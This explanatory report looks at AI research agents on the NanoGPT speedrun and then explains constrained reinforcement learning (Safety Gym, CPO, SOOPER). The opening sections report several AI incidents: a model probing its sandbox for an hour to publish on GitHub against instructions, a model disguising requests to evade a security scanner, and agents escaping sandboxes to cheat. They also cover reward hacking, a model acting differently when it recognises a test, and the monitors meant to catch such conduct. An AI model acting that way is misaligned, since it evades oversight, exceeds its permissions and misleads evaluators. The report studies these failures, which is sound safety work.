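### A contest to train a model in fewer steps

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what happened when the company tested its long-running model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that builds AI research agents, explains the rules. The small model has 124 million parameters, and its design and training data are fixed. Participants may change the optimizer, which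 is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights after each step, along with its schedules and a few other settings. An entry counts once the small model's prediction error falls to a set target, and a statistical test guards against lucky runs.

OpenAI's model came up with PowerCool, a schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A high rate speeds up early training, but a rate that never falls leaves the weights bouncing around the best solution, according to *Learning Rate Scheduling*. Engineers therefore lower the rate toward the end, in a phase called the cooldown. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues found in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* that the shape of this decline matters, and that the best shapes balance trying out new weight settings against refining the current ones.

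PowerCool makes the rate fall along a power law. The general form of such a cooldown is

η = η_max · u^p,

where η_max is the learning rate when the cooldown begins, u is the share of the cooldown still to come, and p sets the shape. The table shows the learning rate as a percentage of η_max for three values of p.

| Cooldown still to come | p = 1 (straight line) | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
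| 75% | 75% | 71% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 25% | 25% | 19% | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

When p is above 1, the rate drops faster at first and then stays near zero for longer, so more of the cooldown goes to small corrections.

The contest's reference method needs 3,500 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the best public record was 3,225 steps when the company began its own runs in the spring. After OpenAI's model posted PowerCool, six successive record entries of 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps cited the post. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the 2,930-step entry while Prime Intellect was testing it. Claude had read the post, adopted its ideas and credited them.

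These records show that others found PowerCool useful, but not how many steps it saved, because the entries combined it with other methods. The idea also had precedents, including *Optimal Learning-Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, which in February 2026 derived a power-law decline to zero as the best schedule for one class of learning problems. PowerCool was effective in the contest, but it was a much smaller invention than the Erdős proof.

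### How the result became public

OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and submitted PowerCool on GitHub. Earlier models that met the same obstacle gave up on that part of the task.

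OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. All six records therefore cite a post that the model should not have made. This leak did little harm and helped the contest, but if the model had published confidential code, closing the page would also have been too late to keep others from seeing it.

The breach is closer to unsafe exploration than to an exploit, because the harm came from the attempt to get out. PowerCool did reduce the number of training steps, and posting it on GitHub did not improve that number.

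The second incident was more clearly an attempted exploit. While working on another problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them even though they were private. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the next one. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a separate case that July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to cheat.

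### Conflicting instructions

The conflict between Slack and GitHub probably explains why the model tried to post publicly, but not why it broke through a barrier to do so. A person who had misread the instructions would normally stop and ask when the connection was blocked. OpenAI also mentions no such conflict in the second incident.

Clearer instructions do reduce cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more often with a warning than without one.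 The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure.

Ignorance of what users want is not a sufficient explanation either. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, described models that cheated on METR's tasks even though they could recognize, when asked, that users would not want this.

OpenAI's model may have lost track of its instructions. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions. When it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within its limits for longer. Forgetting could explain the GitHub post, but it less easily explains the attempt to evade a scanner, because the model described the attempt as evasion while making it.

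### Persistence is not the same as exploration in training

Training updates a model's weights after it explores, but the speedrun was an evaluation, in which the weights normally stay fixed. When one way out failed, the model tried another. It would have retained what it learned from its failures only until the session ended.

The formula for finding rare behavior applies in both settings. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1 percent chance of success, independently of the others. A model that stops after three attempts gets through about 3 percent of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts gets through about 95 percent of the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

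A stronger model may also make better attempts and learn more from each failure. OpenAI describes the earlier models as less persistent, but they were probably less capable too. OpenAI's comparison can't show whether they would have escaped if they had kept going for an hour.

Training could have produced the persistence in two ways. The model may have learned a general habit of working around obstacles because attempts that continued earned more reward than attempts that stopped. Such a reward does not distinguish software bugs from security barriers, so the breach would have been a new use of a useful habit. Alternatively, some training environments may have had weak sandboxes, and the model may have earned reward specifically for escaping them, which would make the breach a learned exploit. OpenAI's account does not describe the training tasks, so readers cannot tell which happened. OpenAI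 also does not report repeating the speedrun without the instruction about GitHub or forcing an earlier model to keep trying, two simple tests that would narrow down the other causes.

### The same contest without a breach

Prime Intellect's experiments are an imperfect comparison. In the spring, the company had two agents work on the speedrun for two weeks, and they made about 10,000 training runs. One agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and kept stopping to ask for directions, despite instructions to continue. In its first session it sat idle for about 22 hours in total. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and almost never stopped, but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. The agent that kept stopping set the better record, 2,930 steps against 2,950, partly because a restart led it to look up a new method that someone else had published.

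Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, describes a larger experiment with 153 runs and 18 models. The company instructed each agent never to stop or ask for input, and some runs lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access. Another language model audited every run each hour. After hundreds of reports showed no cheating or sandbox escapes, the company stopped the hourly audits and instead checked for cheating when it reviewed the runs.

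The best of these agents, Claude Fable 5, started from a method that needed 3,290 steps and reduced that to 2,726. The latest human record claim was 2,600. Some of its later gains came from combining two changes that each made training worse alone. But none of the models invented a fundamentally new method.

The design of the task may explain much of the difference. An agent claimed a record by running a local script, which trained the model eight times with random seeds that the agent could not change. Nothing in the task required an outside connection. Prime Intellect had also closed loopholes that agents used in earlier experiments, such as running extra trials until a result passed the statistical test. This suggests that long, persistent search need not lead to a breach when an agent can complete the task without crossing the barriers. But these were different models from OpenAI's, and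 an audit can miss things.

### The pause and the restored access

OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these. The company also trained the model to remember instructions, turned the observed failures into new tests, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing during long sessions.

OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, whereas its older controls checked actions one at a time. A series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a result nobody would approve. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Using such a monitor to supervise a running model is different from using its outputs to train one.

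To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model looked through other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, many processes had frozen and every command hung, so the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop. That command timed out before it took effect, so the mild outcome was partly luck.

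OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before its July report. That is encouraging, but the company was evaluating its own fix and gave no detection rates. The replays could not exactly recreate the original situations, and they tested mainly for kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

### Must stronger search mean more exploits?

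To exploit a loophole, an agent must find it and then use it. Better search makes the agent more likely to find loopholes, but training and instructions can make it less likely to use them. Suppose one model finds a loophole in 20 percent of tasks and uses half of those it finds, so it exploits a loophole in 10 percent of tasks. A stronger model that finds loopholes in 60 percent of tasks but uses only 5 percent of them does so in 3 percent of tasks.

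Recent test results are consistent with this. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

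| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Greater ability does not always bring more exploits. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model in the test cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Thaman and others found higher exploit rates after reinforcement learning, but developers can evidently bring the rates down again. Small differences between models could be noise, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large for that.

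Low cheating rates are less reassuring for long tasks. If a model had a 0.8 percent chance of cheating at each of 100 independent opportunities in one session, it would cheat at least once in about 55 percent of sessions. Real opportunities are not independent, and a model that reliably respects one kind of boundary may never cross it. Still, a rate measured on ordinary tasks doesn't directly apply to a model that works for days.

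### Behavior under test

The rates could also be misleadingly low if models behave better when they recognize a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, looked for this effect with a honeypot, a test environment that tempts the model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

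This resembles the Absent Supervisor gridworld, where an agent could earn the most reward by taking the safe route only when watched. A more innocent reading is that the added line tells the model what its users care about, and so works like the warnings in Kouremetis's experiment. Both readings predict a drop, but they differ on what the model would do in real work, where nobody adds the line.

peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative. In most of the other honeypots, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated, and its average across the set was about 10 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Yet on a regular programming task with a flawed scoring system, it did exploit the flaws. peralice's impression was that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 mainly avoids a narrower class of exploits.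 Gray Swan's equal scores for the two models are compatible with that impression, but the honeypot result doesn't show that Fable 5.2 recognized Gray Swan's scenarios as tests.

The same uncertainty affects evidence about sandbox escapes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a related Anthropic model became better at finding software flaws while breaking out of its sandbox less, as one would hope after the PowerCool incident. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the test transcripts, the audit linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication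 of whether those choices made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

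## Safety Gym: setting a limit on harm

A penalty for dying can stop an agent in Montezuma's Revenge from jumping over skulls, and a penalty for damage can stop a rescue robot from searching for survivors. Designers who put harm into the reward have to guess a penalty large enough to prevent the harm but small enough that the agent still does its task. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them set a limit on harm instead, and the training algorithm finds the penalty that keeps the agent within it. In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated obstacle courses for robots, to measure how well such algorithms work.

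### A limit instead of a price

OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the *Safety Gym* benchmark gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designers can instead constrain the collision rate to a level they find acceptable, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that limit.

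The right size for a penalty can be hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned high rewards but left the safe zone very often. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

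Researchers describe such tasks as constrained Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit d. The aim is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected total reward and J_c is the expected total cost. A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

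Suppose a delivery robot can follow two policies, and the limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The fast policy earns a reward of 20 and takes 60 unsafe steps. The careful policy earns 8 and takes 10. The robot earns the most reward within the limit by choosing the fast policy at random in 30 percent of episodes and the careful policy in the rest. Its average number of unsafe steps is then 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25, and its average reward is 11.6. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best policy under constraints may have to randomize in this way.

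### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve the problem combines reward and cost in one formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which can't be negative, sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy stays within the limit, the lowest value L can take for any λ is the policy's reward, J_r. The policy with the highest such value is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

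Training alternates between two steps. First, the algorithm holds λ fixed and improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, which any reinforcement learning method can do. Then it adjusts the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

where α is a step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it.

The table shows the delivery robot example with α = 0.004, assuming that the robot always switches to the policy with the better score. In the first round, the fast policy exceeds the limit by 35, so λ rises by 0.004 × 35 = 0.14.

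| Round | λ | Fast policy: 20 − 60λ | Careful policy: 8 − 10λ | Choice | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 8 | Fast | 60 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 11.6 | 6.6 | Fast | 60 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 5.2 | Careful | 10 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 6.8 | 5.8 | Fast | 60 | 0.36 |

The two policies score the same when the multiplier λ is 0.24, and λ keeps crossing that value. Over many rounds, the robot uses the fast policy about 30 percent of the time. Its average cost meets the limit, but every fast round exceeds the limit by 35.

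A neural network changes gradually instead of switching between two policies, so the swings are smaller, but they still happen. Achiam and colleagues used this method to train a four-legged robot, which stayed near its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In simpler tasks, they tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept costs within the limit but could sharply reduce the reward.

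### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to prevent such spikes. The Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next, but CPO calculates a new one each time. CPO collects episodes with the current policy and uses them to predict how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within d and move the policy no further than a set distance δ.

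Suppose the current cost is 22, the limit is 25, and the change that would raise reward the most would add 6 to the cost. A Lagrangian agent with a low multiplier might make that change, reach a cost of 28, and raise the multiplier afterward. CPO would look for a change that adds no more than 3. If the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted change can bring it back, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost.

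The predictions can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the cost after each update:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, which makes later costs count for less, and ε is the largest expected effect of the new policy's choice of action on cost in any situation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. But if the cost of each step is at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound doesn't restrict it at all. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, which is much better than the bound requires.

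### Robots, tasks and hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a harder test with three robots. Point slides and turns on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of highlighted buttons, or push a box to a series of targets.

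The obstacles include danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step in which a robot does something the course defines as unsafe adds 1 to a total that is subject to a limit. The benchmark has 18 courses, with two levels of difficulty for each combination of robot and task. The layout changes every episode, so a robot can't memorize a safe route. In the experiments, each episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was 25, so a robot could do something unsafe in an average of 2.5 percent of its steps.

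The researchers measured the reward at the end of training, the amount by which the final cost exceeded the limit, and the average cost over the whole training run. The last measure includes the harm a robot does while learning, even if it ends up with a safe policy.

### The 2019 comparison

The table shows averages over all 18 courses as multiples of the result for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. PPO and another standard algorithm, TRPO, used only the reward in training.

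| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian agents nearly met the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but removed less than half of the excess cost. This reversed the 2017 result, though Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder courses. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that CPO had used in 2017. They tuned all the algorithms by hand, so a better-tuned CPO might have done better.

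The two Lagrangian versions did worse with Doggo than the averages suggest. PPO taught it to walk and collect rewards. The Lagrangian versions kept costs close to the limit but earned only 0 and 5 percent as much reward as PPO.

### Newer algorithms

Later tests have not settled which method is best. In experiments on Safety-Gymnasium, a 2023 successor to the benchmark, *SteinGate* (2026) found that Lagrangian agents stayed above the cost limit, contrary to the 2019 result. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a successor that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. They trained seven constrained methods for 500 million steps each, usually with ten repeats, and kept the cost limit at 25. No method was best on every task, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved.

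Some newer methods do well on courses that resemble the ones Doggo failed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports violation rates below 0.5 percent on the goal tasks for Car and Doggo, with rewards close to those of the best competing methods. But Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, note that when the limit is zero, existing methods often keep violating it or become too cautious to do the task. Their method reserves part of each update for reducing violations and uses the rest to increase reward.

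*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) deals with the early part of training, when the agent doesn't yet know where the limit lies. The method repeatedly calculates a somewhat safer set of action probabilities and trains the network to imitate it, rather than forcing each new policy to meet the limit at once. The paper proves that methods of this kind converge on safe policies. Even the simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned competitors.

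*Embedding Safety into RL* changes CPO's measure of distance between policies so that every policy an update can reach is safe. In theory, this guarantees that the agent meets its constraints throughout training. In experiments, it reduced violations and kept rewards competitive.

### When violations cancel out

The delivery robot shows why an average over training can be misleading. In ten episodes, three fast ones exceed the limit by a total of 105, and seven careful ones stay below it by a total of 105. An ordinary measure adds these together, so the violation is zero. A strong measure counts only the excess, so the violation grows by 105 every ten episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anesthesia, where a few serious breaches can do irreversible harm.

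Their algorithm, FlexDOME, adds a safety margin and damping terms to the Lagrangian method. The margin sets the target below the limit, and it starts large and shrinks as the agent learns about its environment. The damping terms reduce swings in the policy and the multiplier. The researchers proved that the total excess stays nearly constant however many episodes T the agent trains for. For earlier methods whose final policy also converges, the guarantees allowed the excess to grow almost in proportion to T.

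This safety reduces the agent's reward. Over T episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit can grow as fast as T^(5/6). At that rate, the average loss per episode shrinks as T^(−1/6), so cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many episodes.

The excess is nearly constant but not zero, and the proof allows an initial period in which every episode may break the limit. Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on small random problems with 20 situations and five actions. It kept violations near zero, while total violations kept growing under two other methods. However, they had divided the theoretical safety margin by 100,000 because it was too cautious, so the tests provide little evidence of how practical the proven version is.

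### Rare disasters within an average limit

FlexDOME's strong measure still uses the expected cost of each policy, which can hide rare disasters. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does one that takes none in 97.5 percent of episodes and 1,000 in each of the rest.

A designer can instead limit the chance of a very costly episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained agents to exceed a total cost of 100 in at most 2 percent of episodes. Such episodes are too rare to count reliably during training, so their method, Canary, estimates the risk from the mean cost μ and the standard deviation σ. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance:

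P(cost ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²).

To guarantee a chance of at most 2 percent, x must be at least 7σ. If σ is 10, the mean cost can be no higher than 30. An engineer who assumed that costs followed a bell curve would allow a mean of about 79. But in two of the three test environments, the rates at which trained agents exceeded the limit were 30,000 times and 2 million times what a bell curve would predict.

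The table shows results on a version of Safety Gym's easier goal course for Point.

| Method | Episodes above a cost of 100 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, without a limit | 51.2% | 69.0 |
| CPO, with a limit on the share of such episodes | 6.0% | 12.1 |
| CPO, with a limit on the average cost of the worst 2% | 1.5% | 6.4 |
| Canary | 1.1% | 4.0 |

Canary met the 2 percent limit in 87 percent of its training runs, but it earned only about 6 percent as much reward as PPO. Some of that shortfall is unnecessary, because Cantelli's inequality also rules out policies that would have met the limit.

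Even a 2 percent limit allows two bad episodes in a hundred. Some harms require a limit on every step, such as a maximum force for a robot's motors or a minimum distance between cars. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce these limits with a separate filter that blocks or corrects an action before the robot carries it out.

### Harms that nobody listed

A constraint covers only the harms that the designers include in the cost. Safety Gym's easier goal courses each contain a vase, and its easier pushing courses contain a pillar, but hitting either object adds nothing to the cost. A robot could hit the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety score.

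An agent could also exploit the way a cost is measured. In Safety Gym, a violent collision with a pillar that lasts one step adds 1 to the cost, while leaning gently on the pillar for ten steps adds 10. Hitting two objects at once adds no more than hitting one. Ray and colleagues do not report any agents that exploited this.

The closest documented case is the drone race described by Pasumarti and colleagues. The leading drone was penalized only for its own crashes, and it made its rival hit a gate. A limit on each drone's own crashes would also not have counted the rival's crash against the leader.

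Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints don't make it easier to specify what people want, but only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that designers can train cost functions on human judgments, as they already do with reward functions. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks more easily than goals do, since a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. Their experiments did not test this conjecture.

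The objection is right that a constraint misses any harm that a penalty on the same cost would miss. Once the multiplier settles, a Lagrangian agent behaves like an agent with a fixed penalty. But a constraint has the advantage of adjusting the penalty when circumstances change. With a fixed penalty of 0.3 per unsafe step, the delivery robot's careful policy scores 5 and its fast policy scores 2, so the robot uses the careful one. If the rewards double, the fast policy scores 22 and the careful one 13, so the robot speeds up. Under a constraint, the multiplier would rise until the average cost returned to 25.

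Exploration changes circumstances in the same way. A penalty that used to deter an agent may stop doing so once the agent discovers a strategy that earns more reward, as when the four-legged robot learned to run. A constraint responds to such discoveries while leaving the agent free to use any strategy that stays within the limit. Designers can also track cost separately from reward, and a sudden rise in cost shows that the agent has found something harmful, if cost includes that harm.

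### Learning the limit by breaking it

Most constrained agents have to cause harm before they can learn to avoid it. Ray and colleagues point out that agents that learn only from their latest experience, as all of theirs did, must keep having unsafe experiences to know what is unsafe. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A robot that exactly met the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout training would take 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained ten times as long, so it would take 2.5 million.

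Rare harms give the agent even less to learn from. Point and Car collected a batch of 30 episodes for each update. If a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each episode, only about 0.3 percent of batches will contain one. In all the others, its measured cost is zero, so neither the Lagrangian multiplier nor CPO will push the agent to avoid it. Yet over 10,000 episodes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent.

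This matters little in a simulator. For physical machines, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its limit while the multiplier is still adapting, and that engineers often need separate safeguards during and after training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to prevent violations throughout learning by giving the agent a cautious policy to fall back on.

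## SOOPER: exploring outward from a cautious policy

A constrained agent can break its cost limit many times during training and still end within it. Safe exploration in the strict sense does not allow this. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require every policy the agent uses while learning to keep its expected cost within the limit. Other researchers go further and try to keep the agent from ever entering an unsafe state.

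An agent that knows nothing can't meet either standard, because its first action might be a disaster. It needs a safe place to start and some reason to think that what it learns there also holds nearby.

### Growing a set of safe states

When doctors choose among many patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, they can start with patterns they know to be safe and move gradually to similar ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents an algorithm based on this approach, called SafeOpt.

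Let m(x) be the safety margin of option x, which is how far its result lies above the lowest acceptable level. Let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance between options. A test of x then certifies every option x′ for which

m(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0.

Suppose the options lie along a line, L is 1, and the margin at position 0 is 2. Even if the margin falls as fast as it can, it stays at or above zero for 2 units in each direction, so every option from −2 to 2 is safe. The agent can now test position 2, and the result may show that more options are safe. The table tracks the right-hand edge of the safe set.

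| Position tested | Measured margin | Safe set now reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 |

Expansion stops at 4, where no margin is left. This result depends on L being correct. An engineer who assumed L was 0.5 would conclude from the test at position 2 that everything up to 5 was safe, although the true margin at 5 could be −1.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lower end of a confidence interval in place of m(x). It calculates the interval with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every option, tested or not. If the interval at position 0 runs from 1.7 to 2.3, SafeOpt certifies only 1.7 units in each direction. It then tests the most uncertain option among those that could enlarge the safe set or be the best. Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt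 tests only safe options and comes close to the best one it can safely reach.

Robots also have to travel between the places they test, so Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) added two conditions in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, enters a state only if the state is safe and the agent can also reach it safely and get back. They tested it with a simulated rover on a map of a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, where the rover could drive down into a crater but not climb out.

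SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. It left out some safe ground near the crater because it had too little data to certify that ground as safe. A version that ignored whether the rover could get back soon got stuck, and both random exploration and a version that ignored the slope limit attempted unsafe moves. The researchers used narrower confidence intervals than their proof requires, because the wider ones would have made the rover more cautious.

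Both algorithms check possible states or options one by one, which is impractical for complex robots. For a robot described by ten measurements, a grid with 100 values for each would have 10²⁰ cells.

### When to fall back

SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, needs a cautious policy instead of such a list. This policy already keeps costs within the limit, and the agent may depart from it as long as it can still return without exceeding the limit. Engineers can train the cautious policy in a simulator or on recorded data. It may be slow, but it has to be safe in every version of the world that they consider plausible.

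SOOPER also learns a model of the world, using a group of neural networks that each predict what will happen after an action. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations, so SOOPER uses the differences between them to measure uncertainty.

Before each action, SOOPER calculates

Φ = C + γᵗ · Q(s, a).

C is the cost so far in the episode. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action a in state s and follows the cautious policy afterward. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at each predicted step. The factor γᵗ discounts costs that come later. If Φ is below the budget d, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

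The table gives a made-up example with a budget of 25 and no discounting.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted further cost | Surcharge for uncertainty | Φ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, early in training | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | Fall back |
| Same shortcut, after more data | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 | Take the shortcut |
| Route through known hazards | 10 | 18 | 1 | 29 | Fall back |

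The shortcut was within the safety limit all along, but the agent had to learn more before it could use it. More data would not let the agent use the third route, because its predicted cost is over the limit even without the penalty for uncertainty.

### Practicing in the learned model

The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where a collision does no damage. A simulated episode ends when Φ reaches the budget, and the agent then receives as reward a low estimate of what the cautious policy would have earned from that point. If this estimate is 12 and the agent can find a route worth 20 that stays within the budget, it learns to take that route instead of falling back on the cautious policy. If it finds no better route, it can rely on the cautious policy without losing reward.

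The agent also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, much like the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. This leads it to collect real data where the data would improve the model most, which reduces the penalty for uncertainty and can allow new actions. Many earlier methods explored without regard to the task before looking for a good policy. SOOPER does both at once, updating the model and retraining the policy after each real episode.

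Wendl and colleagues tested several of these parts separately. Without the early endings, the agent had no sign during practice that it was triggering the fallback, and it kept incurring high costs in two tasks. They also varied the bonus in one of those tasks. With no bonus, the agent explored too little to enlarge its range of safe behavior, and with a very large bonus, it spent too much time exploring.

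### What the proofs assume

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bounded the total reward that the agent loses over N episodes compared with the best policy within the limit. The loss grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ measures how much information the agent could gain about its environment. If Γ grows slowly, the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero. But if Γ grows as fast as the seventh root of N, the bound grows in proportion to N and no longer shows any improvement.

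The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The environment, reward and cost change smoothly, and the engineers know how fast they can change.
- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The true environment always lies within the range that the model considers plausible.
- From any state, the cautious policy incurs no more future cost than the best policy within the limit.

The third assumption is hard to verify for neural networks, which can all make the same wrong prediction. Wendl and colleagues report that their networks gave reliable estimates of uncertainty in practice, but this is an experimental finding, not part of the proof. The fourth assumption means the agent can't enter a state that the best policy could leave safely but the cautious policy could not.

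The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so, like the average limits in Safety Gym, it can permit a rare disaster. Wendl and colleagues leave for future work limits on the probability of entering particular states. They also leave open the case where an agent must learn without resets between episodes.

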